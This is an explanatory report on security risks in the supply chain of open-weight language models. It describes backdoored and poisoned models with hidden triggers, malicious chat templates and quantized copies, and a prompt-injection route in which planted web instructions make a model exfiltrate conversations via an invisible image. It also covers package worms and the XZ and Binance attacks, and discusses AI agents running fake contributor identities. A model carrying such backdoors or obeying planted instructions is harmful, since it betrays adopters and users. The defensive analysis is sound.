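# Open-source large language models as a security risk: what a well-resourced, patient adversary could do

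## What does an organisation take in when it adopts an open-source language model?

A large language model is a program that reads text and predicts what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, alter it and run it without asking. People usually call these published models "open-source". The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes their growing use to lower cost, a narrowing gap in performance and a wish for more control over AI.

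An organisation that runs a model on its own machines (the *adopter*) does gain control, because it can keep its data in-house and no supplier can change the model overnight. But it also takes in the work of many people it has never met. Everything a deployed model depends on, from the training data to the sites that distribute the files, makes up the *LLM supply chain*. In *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) sort this chain into artifacts (data, models, prompts, code), platforms, toolchains and finished applications. They surveyed research on its risks up to the end of 2024 and found that 71.9% of the works dealt with artifacts, 3.6% with platforms and 2.6% with toolchains. Researchers have therefore studied models and data much more than the sites and tools that nearly every model passes through.

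### Open source and open weight

In ordinary software, open source means that the author publishes the human-readable source code under a licence that lets others use and change it. A reader can study the code, rebuild the program and check whether the result matches the version the author distributes. The weights of a language model are more like the finished program. The equivalent of the source code would be the training data, the training code and the settings, and few developers publish all of these. The American research institute Ai2 does, and it describes the weights as only one part of what it releases, alongside the training data (Ai2, 2026). Most developers publish only the weights. A model is *open-weight* if anyone may download and run it, whether or not its data and code are public.

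European law does not clearly separate the two terms. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) explain that the EU's AI Act treats a model as open-source if people may access, use, modify and distribute it, and if its weights, architecture and information on its use are public. The training data need not be public, so a model can legally be open-source even if nobody outside the developer has seen the data. The developer of an open-source general-purpose model must publish a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, but is exempt from the Act's fuller documentation duties unless the model is powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk".

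### The path of one model

Suppose an insurer wants an assistant to answer its staff's questions about claims and chooses an open-weight model from Hugging Face, the largest *model hub* (a public site for downloading models and datasets). The model goes through seven steps before the assistant answers its first question, and the insurer fully controls only the last step.

| Step | Who controls it | What the adopter can inspect |
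|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The developer, and indirectly anyone whose text it collects | Usually a summary; the full data only for fully open models |
| Training | The developer | Reports and test scores, but not the training run |
| Release of weights | Whoever holds the developer's account on the hub | The files, their hashes, the licence and any documentation |
| Conversion and quantization | A redistributor, often a small firm or a volunteer | The converted file, but seldom proof of what went into it |
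| Download | The operator of the hub | Account name, version history, scan results |
| Serving | The authors of the serving software and its libraries; the adopter configures it | The source code, where the software is open source |
| Connection to tools and data | The adopter | Everything |

**Data.** The developer collects far more text from web pages, books and code archives than any staff could read, so it relies on software to filter it. *Data poisoning* means planting material in that collection so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Supply Chain*, warn that common cleaning methods are simple, often rule-based, and easy to get around. Even when a dataset is published, the source of its data may be undocumented. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a study by Kapitsaki of 11,682 documentation pages for popular datasets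 on Hugging Face, of which only 3.47% described the source of the data.

**Training.** The computer gives the model a stretch of text, measures how badly it predicted the next piece, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Further rounds on example conversations and human ratings then turn the text predictor into an assistant. Training reinforces whatever fits the examples, so the model learns a planted pattern in the same way as a legitimate one. The result can be a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a *trigger* (a word, context or date chosen by the attacker). The insurer's assistant might assess claims properly for years but recommend payment whenever a letter contains one odd phrase. Ordinary tests would miss this unless they happened to include that phrase.

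To release a model, the developer uploads a folder, or repository. It contains the model's weights, some settings, a tokenizer that cuts text into the units the model reads, and sometimes Python code. The *safetensors* file format stores the weights as plain numbers and runs no code on loading, whereas the older *pickle* format can run code as soon as someone opens the file. Documentation is optional in practice. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found a documentation page, or model card, in 66.4% of model repositories, and they checked only that the page existed.

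The folder also holds a *chat template*. A language model reads one long string of text and has no built-in way to tell who is speaking. The template is a small program that marks each turn of the conversation as coming from the operator, the user or the model, then joins the turns into the exact text the model reads. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that the template runs every time somebody uses the model and can contain conditions and loops like any other program. Users generally think of it as formatting.

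**Conversion and quantization.** Developers mostly publish weights at full precision, which may make the model too large for the insurer's hardware. A model with 28 billion weights takes up 56 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. *Quantization* shrinks the model by storing its weights at lower precision. In the simplest form, the software picks a step size *s*, stores each weight *w* as the whole number *q* = round(*w*/*s*), and uses *s* × *q* in place of *w* when the model runs. With a step size of 0.1, a weight of 0.237 is stored as 2 and used as 0.2. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 14 gigabytes, usually with little loss in the quality of its answers.

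Third parties do most of the converting, shrinking and further training of released models. These *redistributors* publish the results, often as *GGUF* files, which pack a model's weights, settings and chat template together so that it can be run locally. Shrinking a model by quantization changes nearly every number in it, and Hu and colleagues cite research in which the original model was sound but the compressed version contained a backdoor.

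A redistributor, or the insurer itself, may also add an *adapter*. The most common type, LoRA, leaves a large table of weights *W* unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin tables, *B* and *A*, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. Two thin tables of 4,096 by 16 hold about 131,000 in total, under 1% as many. Adapters therefore take less computing power to train and are small enough to share easily, but a small download from one more stranger can change how the whole model behaves.

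**Download and serving.** The hub stores the files and scans them. Hu and colleagues report that attackers can bypass these scans, and researchers have found malicious models on Hugging Face. Serving software then loads the weights, applies the template and returns the answers. The insurer's engineers could in principle review this software because it is conventional, but it depends on many libraries by other authors.

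**Tools and company data.** Finally, the insurer connects the assistant to its claims archive, its e-mail and perhaps its payment system. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, regard this as the step that changes how much harm a manipulated model can do. Without tools, a manipulated chatbot can only produce bad text, but a connected one can also be led to read, write, send or execute something. The insurer cannot undo what happened at the earlier steps, but it decides how much a compromised model could reach.

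### Why nobody can review weights line by line

A programmer who hides a backdoor in source code has to write code that checks for the trigger and code that acts on it. A reviewer who reached those lines could understand them, even if the programmer had disguised them well. Code review relies on this, and it works often enough to be worth doing.

A model's weights are tables of numbers, with no lines of code to inspect. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. A single weight, such as 0.237, has no meaning by itself. Its effect depends on the input and on millions of other weights, and it plays some part in answers about insurance, French grammar and chess. A backdoor would be spread over many such numbers, none of which would look unusual.

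Reading a model's weights would not tell a person how the model behaves. A lesser problem is that there are too many to read. Hugging Face's *Models* page lists Qwen3.8-27B, a popular model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 28 billion weights. At one per second, reading them all would take almost nine hundred years.

The insurer also cannot realistically check the model by rebuilding it from source. A user of open-source software can do this and compare the result with the published program. To do the same with an open-weight model, the insurer would need the training data and code, which it usually lacks, and a training budget far beyond its means. Even then, the weights might not match exactly, because large training runs rarely repeat to the last digit. The insurer can therefore only test the model from outside or look for statistical traces within it.

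### What hashes and signatures prove

An adopter can at least check that it has the right file by using a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the file by a public formula. With the common SHA-256 formula, the hash is 64 characters long, however large the file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. An adopter can therefore record the hash of the version it tested and refuse any file with a different one, which is called *pinning*.

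A *digital signature* identifies a file's publisher, which a hash alone cannot do. The publisher combines the file's hash with a secret key to produce the signature, and anyone can check it against the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the secret key approved exactly this file. The signature is still valid if that holder is the attacker, if the attacker has stolen the key, or if the developer signed a model that contains a backdoor.

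Quantizing a model also produces a file with a new hash, which the developer's signature does not cover. The insurer would need *provenance*, meaning verifiable evidence of who made the file, from what, and whether it has changed since. Conventional software has standards for this, such as SLSA, which trace a program from source to deployment, but Fogel and colleagues find no equivalent guarantee for the chat templates in open-weight models. An adopter with the hardware can avoid the problem by downloading the developer's original weights and quantizing them itself.

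### How many models, and how many users

A crawl for *Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face at the end of February. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues counted 3,030,698 created by 2 September 2026, and the site's own counter showed 3,192,960 by late October. The site was gaining around 2,000 repositories a day over this period. Many of them are conversions or variants of the same few models.

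The number of companies that depend on them is harder to establish. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, says the platform has more than 18 million users and more than 200,000 companies (Huang, 2026). Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users for 2025. Nvidia is buying the platform, so it has reason to stress the platform's reach, and its count includes companies that only discover or evaluate models there. The count doesn't show how many companies run a downloaded model on live customer data.

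Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face had not closed by 4 December 2026. It still needs regulators' clearance, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The US Justice Department is looking into whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026).

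Downloads are concentrated in a small fraction of Hugging Face's three million repositories. *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (baeke.info, 2026), which summarises Hugging Face's mid-year figures, reports that 1.5% of repositories, roughly 44,000, account for 99.2% of all downloads, while 85.6% have fewer than 200 downloads each. An attacker who uploads an unknown model will probably reach nobody, but one who tampers with a popular model, or with something that popular models share, could reach many users. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face, reports 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family and 82,506 from Google's. The third-largest source is Unsloth, an account that publishes quantized and ready-to-adapt versions of other developers' models.

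Redistributors matter most for models that people run on their own hardware. Fogel and colleagues found that GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of quantized model distributions on Hugging Face in April 2026, with over 1.8 million files in some 180,000 repositories. Those files contained only 3,130 distinct chat templates, so many share the same one. A redistributor's conversion can also have more downloads than the original. On the page that Hugging Face showed in late October, the developer's own version of a model called flint had 14,000 downloads and Unsloth's GGUF version had 178,000. A recent model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had 117,000, while another account's GGUF conversion of it had 1.38 million. For Qwen3.8-27B, the original had more downloads than the most popular conversion on that page. These counts record requests for files, including those from automated scripts, so they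 are a poor guide to how many organisations downloaded a model. Fogel and colleagues observe that users nevertheless read a high count as a sign of safety. An insurer that chose its copy of flint that way would get the redistributor's file.

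## Who is the patient adversary, and what do time and money buy?

Tampering with a popular model, or with software that many models share, takes longer than uploading a bad file. The attacker has to win the trust of the people who run the project or break into their accounts, and then wait for the altered version to spread. Most attackers have neither the money nor the desire to do this. A patient adversary can pay people for months or years before seeing a result, and has a goal valuable enough to justify the wait.

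### A scale for attackers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to rank such attackers. It was written for RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, to work out who could steal the weights of a secret model. The report sorts attacking operations into five levels of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5, and each level includes the abilities of those below it. OC2 covers professionals who take whatever is easy to reach. OC3 covers well-known criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which the most capable countries can run more than a hundred times a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations that those countries give top priority.

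RAND's levels describe the attacker and not only the theft, so they are still useful for open-weight models, which nobody needs to steal, and for data poisoning, which RAND left out because it is an unlikely way to steal a model. RAND has since reused the levels in a report on protecting the know-how behind AI systems. The original report lists 38 methods of attack, including deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain, and rates how feasible each would be against an average technology company with basic security. Eight are probably out of reach for attackers below OC4, but the experts RAND consulted agreed that the ratings for AI-specific methods were very uncertain.

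Money mostly buys preparation. A state that already employs the researchers and owns the tools pays far less for each additional attack than an outsider might estimate from, say, the $500,000 cost of finding an unknown flaw in the Chrome browser. RAND cites a 2015 allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on such operations, and a US defence budget for 2020 that includes at least $3.7 billion for them.

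Time lets an attacker build trust and stay hidden. According to RAND, most intrusions by *advanced persistent threats*, the security industry's term for well-resourced attackers who stay inside a system, last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of RAND's experts said that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A count of known cases is therefore too low, though nobody can say by how much. The undercount is no reason to assume that any particular model is compromised.

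RAND's scale combines money, skill and staff in a single number. That is convenient for planning defences, but it can hide an attacker who has little money and a lot of time.

### What the attacker wants

Suppose the insurer from the previous section has connected its assistant to its claims archive. A spy would want to read the claims for as long as possible, and so would need to avoid detection throughout. A saboteur would stay hidden until a chosen day and then have the assistant reject valid claims or delete records. A state might also want access before having any use for it, because access is hard to get quickly in a crisis.

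An attacker who wants to change what people believe about a war or a government would slightly alter the model's answers for everyone who uses it, and the insurer's staff would be a tiny part of that audience. A thief needs access only until the money is gone, which is usually when the victim finds out.

An attacker who compromises a widely used component doesn't have to pick every victim in advance. Even if no intelligence service cares about the insurer's claims, the insurer could receive the same altered file as a defence ministry because both use the same library.

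### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free compression program included in most versions of Linux. Its lead maintainer, Lasse Collin, had more work than he could manage. In 2021 somebody opened an account under the name Jia Tan on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The account made its first contribution to XZ on 7 February 2022, according to the timeline in ControlPlane's *Future Open Source LLM Killchains! A Talk by Vicente Herrera*.

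Other accounts, including Jigar Kumar and krygorin4545, pressured Collin. Investigators suspect that they belonged to the same campaign, since none of them has any visible history in software outside it. Collin was glad to have an apparently willing helper and eventually gave Jia Tan the right to change and publish the program.

The preparations in 2023 looked like routine maintenance. On 28 June Jia Tan added a test, and on 8 July hid it from OSS-Fuzz, a service that looks for faults in open-source programs by feeding them random input. In early 2024 Jia Tan added the attack code, concealed in two files that looked like sample data for tests, which nobody expects to be readable. An altered version of a script that helps turn the source code into a finished program extracted the hidden code and inserted it into XZ's library. The altered script was in the packaged releases but not in the public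 code repository, so a reviewer who read only the repository would have missed it.

The real target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not normally load XZ's library, but several Linux distributions modify it so that it does. On those systems, the hidden code replaced one of OpenSSH's functions and let the holder of a particular secret key run commands on the machine. The code worked only on certain common types of system. There are a great many of these, but ControlPlane exaggerates when it describes XZ as a possible backdoor to every Linux server in the world.

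Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the XZ backdoor while timing some virtual machines for other work. He noticed that failed logins took about half a second longer than before. He published his findings on a security mailing list on 29 March 2024. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) also mentions heavy processor use and errors from a memory-checking tool. Freund had first suspected that someone had tampered with one distribution's copy, and then realised that the XZ project itself was publishing the backdoor.

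Jia Tan had meanwhile adjusted the code and discussed the supposed fixes in public, so Freund thought it unlikely that somebody had merely taken over an honest developer's computer. The trust Jia Tan had earned in one project had also begun to carry over to the Linux kernel, and Delalande (2024), replying the same day in *Re*, hoped that recent kernel changes involving the same person would get extra scrutiny.

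Distributors went back to an older version within hours. The backdoored releases, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, had reached development editions of Linux but few production systems. Some specialists suspect a state was responsible, but nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

After two years of useful work, the attacker had earned the right to publish official releases of XZ Utils. A user who checked the hash of the backdoored version 5.6.1 would therefore have found that it matched, and pinning that version would have kept the backdoor in place. In August 2025, the security company Binarly found that at least 35 ready-made Linux images containing the backdoor were still on Docker Hub, a public download site. Some came from Debian, a major Linux distributor, which chose to keep them as historical records.

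Luck played a large part in Freund's discovery, because he happened to be measuring the right thing. But he could also trace the delay to a library and examine how the library was built. A backdoor in a model's weights would be harder to find this way. The model performs the same multiplications with or without a backdoor, so the backdoor need not cause a delay.

Judging by what became public, a small team could have run the whole operation. It would have needed skilled programmers and somebody willing to support them for two years without results, but not the budget of a top-priority state operation. The approach may not have been unique. In April 2024, two open-source foundations warned that unknown contributors had made similar attempts to gain control of JavaScript projects.

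### Herrera's scenarios for language models

Three months after Freund's discovery, Vicente Herrera gave a talk in Seattle about what such attackers might do to open language models. He laid out several *kill chains*, the steps an attacker takes to get from a first foothold to a goal. ControlPlane, the security company that published the talk, calls the scenarios hypothetical.

The first targets are the people who write AI software. GitHub has a label for projects that need a maintainer, and python-shell, which runs Python programs from another programming environment, was near the top of that list. Python is the main language of machine learning, so whoever took over the project might reach the computers of many AI developers. An attacker could also publish a package under a name that people are likely to install by mistake. Language models had already generated a false name for Hugging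 Face's command-line tool. Someone registered the name to keep attackers from using it, and many people soon tried to install it.

Once on a developer's computer, the attacker looks for a *token*, a stored string that lets software use the developer's Hugging Face account. Two-factor login offers little protection because software using the token does not have to log in again. The attacker then replaces a popular model, and anyone whose software automatically fetches the latest version receives the replacement. Herrera found that most projects did little to encourage users to pin a version. The attacker could also alter a clean download later by getting into the adopter's own storage, and an adopter without signed hashes of the original files would have no way of knowing.

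If stealing an account were too much trouble, the attacker could become a redistributor. Herrera imagined someone taking a good model, quantizing it and paying to advertise, truthfully, that it now runs on a laptop. The altered copy might be a pickle file containing malicious code, or its weights might be changed so that the model steers programmers towards a library the attacker controls, which could give the attacker access to more developers' computers. A general-purpose model might instead give subtly false information that suits a government.

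In another of Herrera's routes, the attacker plants instructions in web content instead of altering the model. When the model reads that content while working, the instructions make it include an invisible image in its answers. Loading the image sends the conversation to the attacker.

Herrera proposed defences along the way:

- Record the hash of every library, including the libraries that other libraries need. A version number alone leaves room for a substituted file.
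- Load weights only from safetensors or another format that cannot run code.
- Test each new model with automated attack tools such as Garak, which tries out many known weaknesses. This takes time and computing power, and Herrera expected only highly regulated organisations to do it.
- Filter what goes into and comes out of the model, and watch for data leaving the system.

Herrera's team found that two popular registries did not scan software packages of about 12 gigabytes or more for known flaws. A simple AI application already needed over 5 gigabytes without the model, so a complete package could easily be too big to scan.

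Much of this would not take long. Copying a token takes moments and an advertising campaign might take weeks, though earning control of a project might take years. Patience is most useful for getting into a trusted position and for staying quiet afterwards. For example, a redistributor could publish accurate conversions for two years and alter only one. Herrera's attacker reached Hugging Face through its users' accounts, but attackers can also target the hub itself, as the July 2026 intrusion there showed.

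### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, after almost five months of preparation. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state-sponsored group. North Korea denied it. The theft began with developers' computers, much as Herrera's scenarios do, though no one has reported that it depended on a tampered language model.

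In June an engineer on Binance's wallet team clicked a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software (Muncaster, 2026, *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*). The engineer was trying to install a popular AI coding tool, according to Greig (2026, *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*). Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and changed the passwords and keys. By then the attackers had learned the engineer's role and who else was on the team.

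In September they used a genuine recruitment site to approach a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. The interviews included a video call with someone posing as the chief executive of a company that did not exist (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). The engineer then downloaded a coding assignment onto a work computer. The assignment contained malicious software that Binance's security tools did not recognise.

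On 20 October, working from the second engineer's computer, the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two more machines. One belonged to the engineer from June and held a credential for installing software on Binance's systems. Nine days later the attackers logged on to the other machine, used the stolen credential and ran a script against the service that approves transfers from Binance's wallets. The first large transfers took four minutes. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the attack began, according to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026).

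The AI tool therefore helped the attackers move from one employee's computer to two others, but they still needed the stolen credential and the script to reach the wallets. Binance's published account, as Muncaster reports it, does not explain how they abused the tool. They may have manipulated a model or used permissions that the tool already had. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. It has also hired the security firm Mandiant and two others to review its security, according to *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026).

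Ori Segal, who runs a security company, thinks the new element was on the victim's side. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal argues that the rest of the attack relied on familiar methods: "None of it required a model." That seems right given the facts so far. For an adopter, the worry is that an intruder can use an internal assistant with broad access even if its model is sound.

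### Do AI agents make patience cheap?

A long campaign normally needs staff. Somebody had to write Jia Tan's code, answer the e-mails and keep the false identity consistent for years. An AI agent, a model that can carry out a series of actions with little supervision, could do much of this work. It could maintain several invented contributors at once, each making small, useful changes to a different project. If that worked, a criminal group might be able to afford the kind of campaign that now suits a state.

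This is plausible, but the two campaigns described here do little to support it. Jia Tan started before capable AI agents existed. According to Constantin, security experts have warned that groups like the one behind the Binance theft may be using AI, but Binance's account describes a fake recruiter, malicious software and stolen credentials, none of which needs an agent.

Criminals also have good reasons to prefer a quick return. A gang has to support its members while it waits, one of them may talk, and a software update may close the way in. AI agents would reduce the wage bill but would not solve most of these problems. The risk of exposure also grows with each month of waiting. Binance caught the June infection and, Greig reports, said it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attempts in 2026.

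Cheap labour could still matter because it lets an attacker run several invented contributors at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each contributor has a 3% chance of exposure each month. An attacker who can afford only one then has about a 48% chance (0.97^24) of keeping that contributor unexposed for two years. With ten, the chance that at least one survives is over 99%, provided that the exposure of one doesn't affect the others.

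That last condition is doubtful. Ten contributors run by the same model might write alike, work at similar hours or share accounts and servers. Once a maintainer had spotted one, others would know what to look for, and the XZ case has already made maintainers warier of eager strangers. Defenders can also use AI to review code or look for odd patterns across projects. Remaining undetected for two years also doesn't guarantee that anyone will hand over control.

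How much an attacker loses by being exposed depends on what the defender discovers. Freund found the backdoor itself, and the XZ campaign collapsed within hours. Binance found one infected computer in June and dealt with it properly, but the attackers kept what they had learned and tried another employee. If the FBI is right about who they were, their theft also shows that state-backed thieves can be patient. Binance and its partners had frozen about $2.85 billion by early November, which left the attackers roughly $3.5 billion for five months' work.

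AI agents would probably save an attacker the most work in open-source projects, where a contributor can build a reputation through code and messages without meeting anyone. Fake interviews with a live chief executive are harder to automate. Much of the software that loads and runs open-weight models comes from open-source projects.

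## How can the software around a model be compromised?

The software that serves the insurer's model depends on *packages*, ready-made code that developers publish on public registries. The main registry for Python is PyPI, and for JavaScript it is npm. When an engineer installs a package, the installer also fetches the other packages it needs (its *dependencies*), sometimes dozens of them. All of this code runs with the engineer's permissions, so malicious code in any one package can read the passwords, keys and files on that computer without tampering with the model.

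Filippo Valsorda, a professional open-source maintainer, looked for the causes of 18 such compromises from 2024 and 2025. Willison, a developer who blogs about software, lists the results. Five began with phishing, about five with stolen long-lived credentials, four with automated build systems that could leak credentials, and one with an expired web domain. In the remaining three, a maintainer had handed control to someone who turned out to be untrustworthy.

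### Taking over a neglected project

An attacker who takes over a project can publish official releases to all its users for as long as they trust the project. Earning that position can take years, as it did with XZ Utils, but an attacker with money can sometimes buy it sooner. Polyfill.io was a free service that sent websites code to make them work in old browsers. New owners acquired its web domain in 2024 and within months appeared to be sending malicious code to more than 100,000 sites.

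If a maintainer's e-mail address uses a domain that has lapsed, an attacker can cheaply register the domain, receive the maintainer's mail and reset the password for the maintainer's package account. An attacker took over the PyPI package ctx this way in May 2022. PyPI now marks an address as unverified when its domain expires, and by August 2025 it had done so for over 1,800 addresses.

Hashes and signatures don't help here, because the attacker's releases are the official ones. An adopter can at least find out which of its dependencies have a single overworked maintainer, then pay for help or switch to another dependency.

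### Stealing the right to publish: LiteLLM

With stolen credentials, an attacker can publish to the same users within hours, but usually loses the access once someone notices.

LiteLLM is a package that lets an application use many language models in the same way. Developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week. On 24 March 2026, someone published two malicious versions on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tentatively traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran as part of its build process. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and credentials stolen through it probably let them publish to PyPI directly. The malicious versions searched each computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, and sent them to the attackers. Installing the second version was enough to start the search.

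A bug exposed the malware by making it start new processes until the computer crashed, according to the security company Trend Micro. Callum McMahon, who reported the attack to PyPI, used Anthropic's model Claude to confirm that a fresh download contained the malicious code.

Accounts differ on how long this lasted. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and Daniel Hnyk, who analysed PyPI's download data, counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figures are probably better, since it runs the registry and measured from the upload. The download counts don't show how many victims there were, because automated systems often install the same package many times a day.

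PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. A *lock file* prevents this by listing the exact version and hash of every package an application uses, including indirect dependencies. The installer rejects anything that doesn't match. LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-to-run bundle of the program and its dependencies) used fixed versions and was not affected by the attack. Many other users would have received LiteLLM because another package they installed depended on it. Hnyk found 2,337 such packages, 88% of which would have accepted the false versions.

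Until July 2026, someone with stolen credentials could add a new file to an old PyPI release, and an adopter who had pinned only the version might have received it. PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method, but it now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old.

Lock files can also cause malware to be reinstalled. An engineer who updated one while the malicious version of LiteLLM was available would have recorded that version's hash, and every later installation from the file would have included the malware.

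### Worms that spread from package to package

*Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) describes how a criminal group called TeamPCP automated such thefts with a worm, Shai-Hulud. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm steals the developer's credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of the developer's own packages, which then infect other developers.

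On 30 April 2026, malware modelled on this worm appeared in Lightning, a package for training models with PyTorch, a popular framework for building neural networks. Teams that fine-tune language models often have Lightning among their dependencies. Semgrep's *Shai-Hulud Themed Malware Found in the PyTorch Lightning AI Training Library* (2026) reports that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 stole credentials when a program loaded the library. The project's own notice, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026), also describes code that appeared to collect credentials.

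Eleven days later an attacker compromised TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages for building websites. TanStack's *Postmortem* dates the first preparations to the afternoon of 10 May and the first false releases to about 26 hours later. The attacker then published 84 versions of 42 packages within six minutes.

TanStack already used *short-lived publishing credentials*. A stolen conventional credential can work for months. Under the newer arrangement, which PyPI calls Trusted Publishing, the registry recognises a project's automated build system and issues it a credential that soon expires. LiteLLM adopted this after the March attack. Short-lived credentials would also have made it harder to attack Axios, a JavaScript package with 101 million downloads a week. Attackers published malware through Axios later that month, after a long-lived credential apparently leaked.

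TanStack's attacker proposed a change to the project's code, and the project's systems automatically tested it. The test left altered files in storage that the release system also used. When a maintainer later approved an unrelated change, the release system loaded those files. Malicious code in them took a fresh publishing credential from the system's memory and used it at once, so the attacker didn't need to steal one in advance.

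The false TanStack releases carried valid provenance. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) calls them the first documented npm malware with valid provenance under the SLSA standard. The records correctly showed that TanStack's build system had produced the files, but an attacker had tampered with that system's inputs. The LiteLLM attacker bypassed the build system, so users would have detected that attack if they had checked for provenance.

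An outside researcher reported the TanStack attack after about 20 minutes. TanStack considers itself lucky, because the malicious code broke the project's tests and made the attack easy to notice. A more careful attacker might have continued for hours longer.

The worm infected roughly 170 packages and also reached AI developers. Mistral (2026), a French company that publishes open-weight models, found fake versions of the packages that programs use to call its models. The attack involved one developer's device. The npm versions didn't work, but the PyPI version collected credentials on Linux computers and was available for about three hours. Mistral found no effect on its wider infrastructure. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI reported that the attack affected two employees and that the attackers took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories.

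### Waiting, scanning and rebuilding

Waiting until each release was a few days old before installing it would have kept out the false versions of both LiteLLM and Mistral's package. Developers call this simple defence a *dependency cooldown*, and PyPI gives three days as an example. The main Python and JavaScript installers added settings for it between September 2025 and April 2026.

The main drawback of delaying updates is that users stay exposed to any serious flaw the new release fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that update packages automatically, skip the delay for security fixes by default.

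A cooldown also relies on someone else finding the malware before the waiting period ends. A three-day cooldown would not have stopped the XZ Utils backdoor, which was in official releases for about a month before it was found. A patient attacker could write code that does nothing for its first few weeks, or that acts only on one company's network. Package attacks have seemed short-lived partly because the conspicuous ones are easiest to find.

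Registries and security companies also scan new packages for malicious code, but even known malware can get through. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the security company Aikido found an already documented version of Shai-Hulud in four new npm releases, and that npm's own scanning had missed it. Attackers can also get in through the scanners themselves, as apparently happened with Trivy at LiteLLM, because scanners run inside the systems they protect.

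Another check is to compare a package with its source code. The false LiteLLM and Axios versions had no matching releases on GitHub, which Willison suggests treating as a warning sign. Google's OSS Rebuild project rebuilds popular packages from source, compares the results with the published files and issues a signed record when they match. Willison counted about 9,500 packages with such records in July 2025. This is a good test for malware that is in the published package but not in its source code, though it can't catch malicious code that a trusted maintainer has put in the source.

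### Criminals and states

Researchers attribute most of these attacks on AI packages to criminals. TeamPCP extorted money from its victims and compromised more than 1,000 organisations, according to *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026). Australian police charged two alleged members on 26 August 2026. Police say the group paid both men in cryptocurrency (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*).

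Somebody had published the source code of the worm's third version in May, so others could use it without the group. In early August, a variant infected over 1,300 npm packages, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. In October, after the arrests, Shai-Hulud appeared in a release of Tensorlake, a package for AI applications (The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026)).

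States also use malicious packages. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* that in August 2026 Amazon blamed a North Korean group for a surge in attacks on open-source software and warned that generative AI was making malicious packages harder to recognise.

An attacker who wants to compromise one particular package may target its maintainer personally, as the Axios attackers did in March. In September the Rust programming language team warned of an apparent campaign against its members and the owners of popular packages. The attackers arranged a video call about a job or contract, then persuaded the target to install something, such as a supposedly missing audio component. This resembles the fake interviews at Binance. It takes more effort per victim than a worm does, but could be worth it for an attacker interested in one widely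 used AI library.

### Look-alike and invented names

An attacker can register a new package in minutes, give it a name close to that of a popular package, and wait for people to mistype the popular name. PyPI gains 700 to 800 projects a day, and most of the malware published there arrives in new packages rather than hijacked ones. A malicious new package gives the attacker the same access to each victim's computer as a hijacked one would, but it starts with no users.

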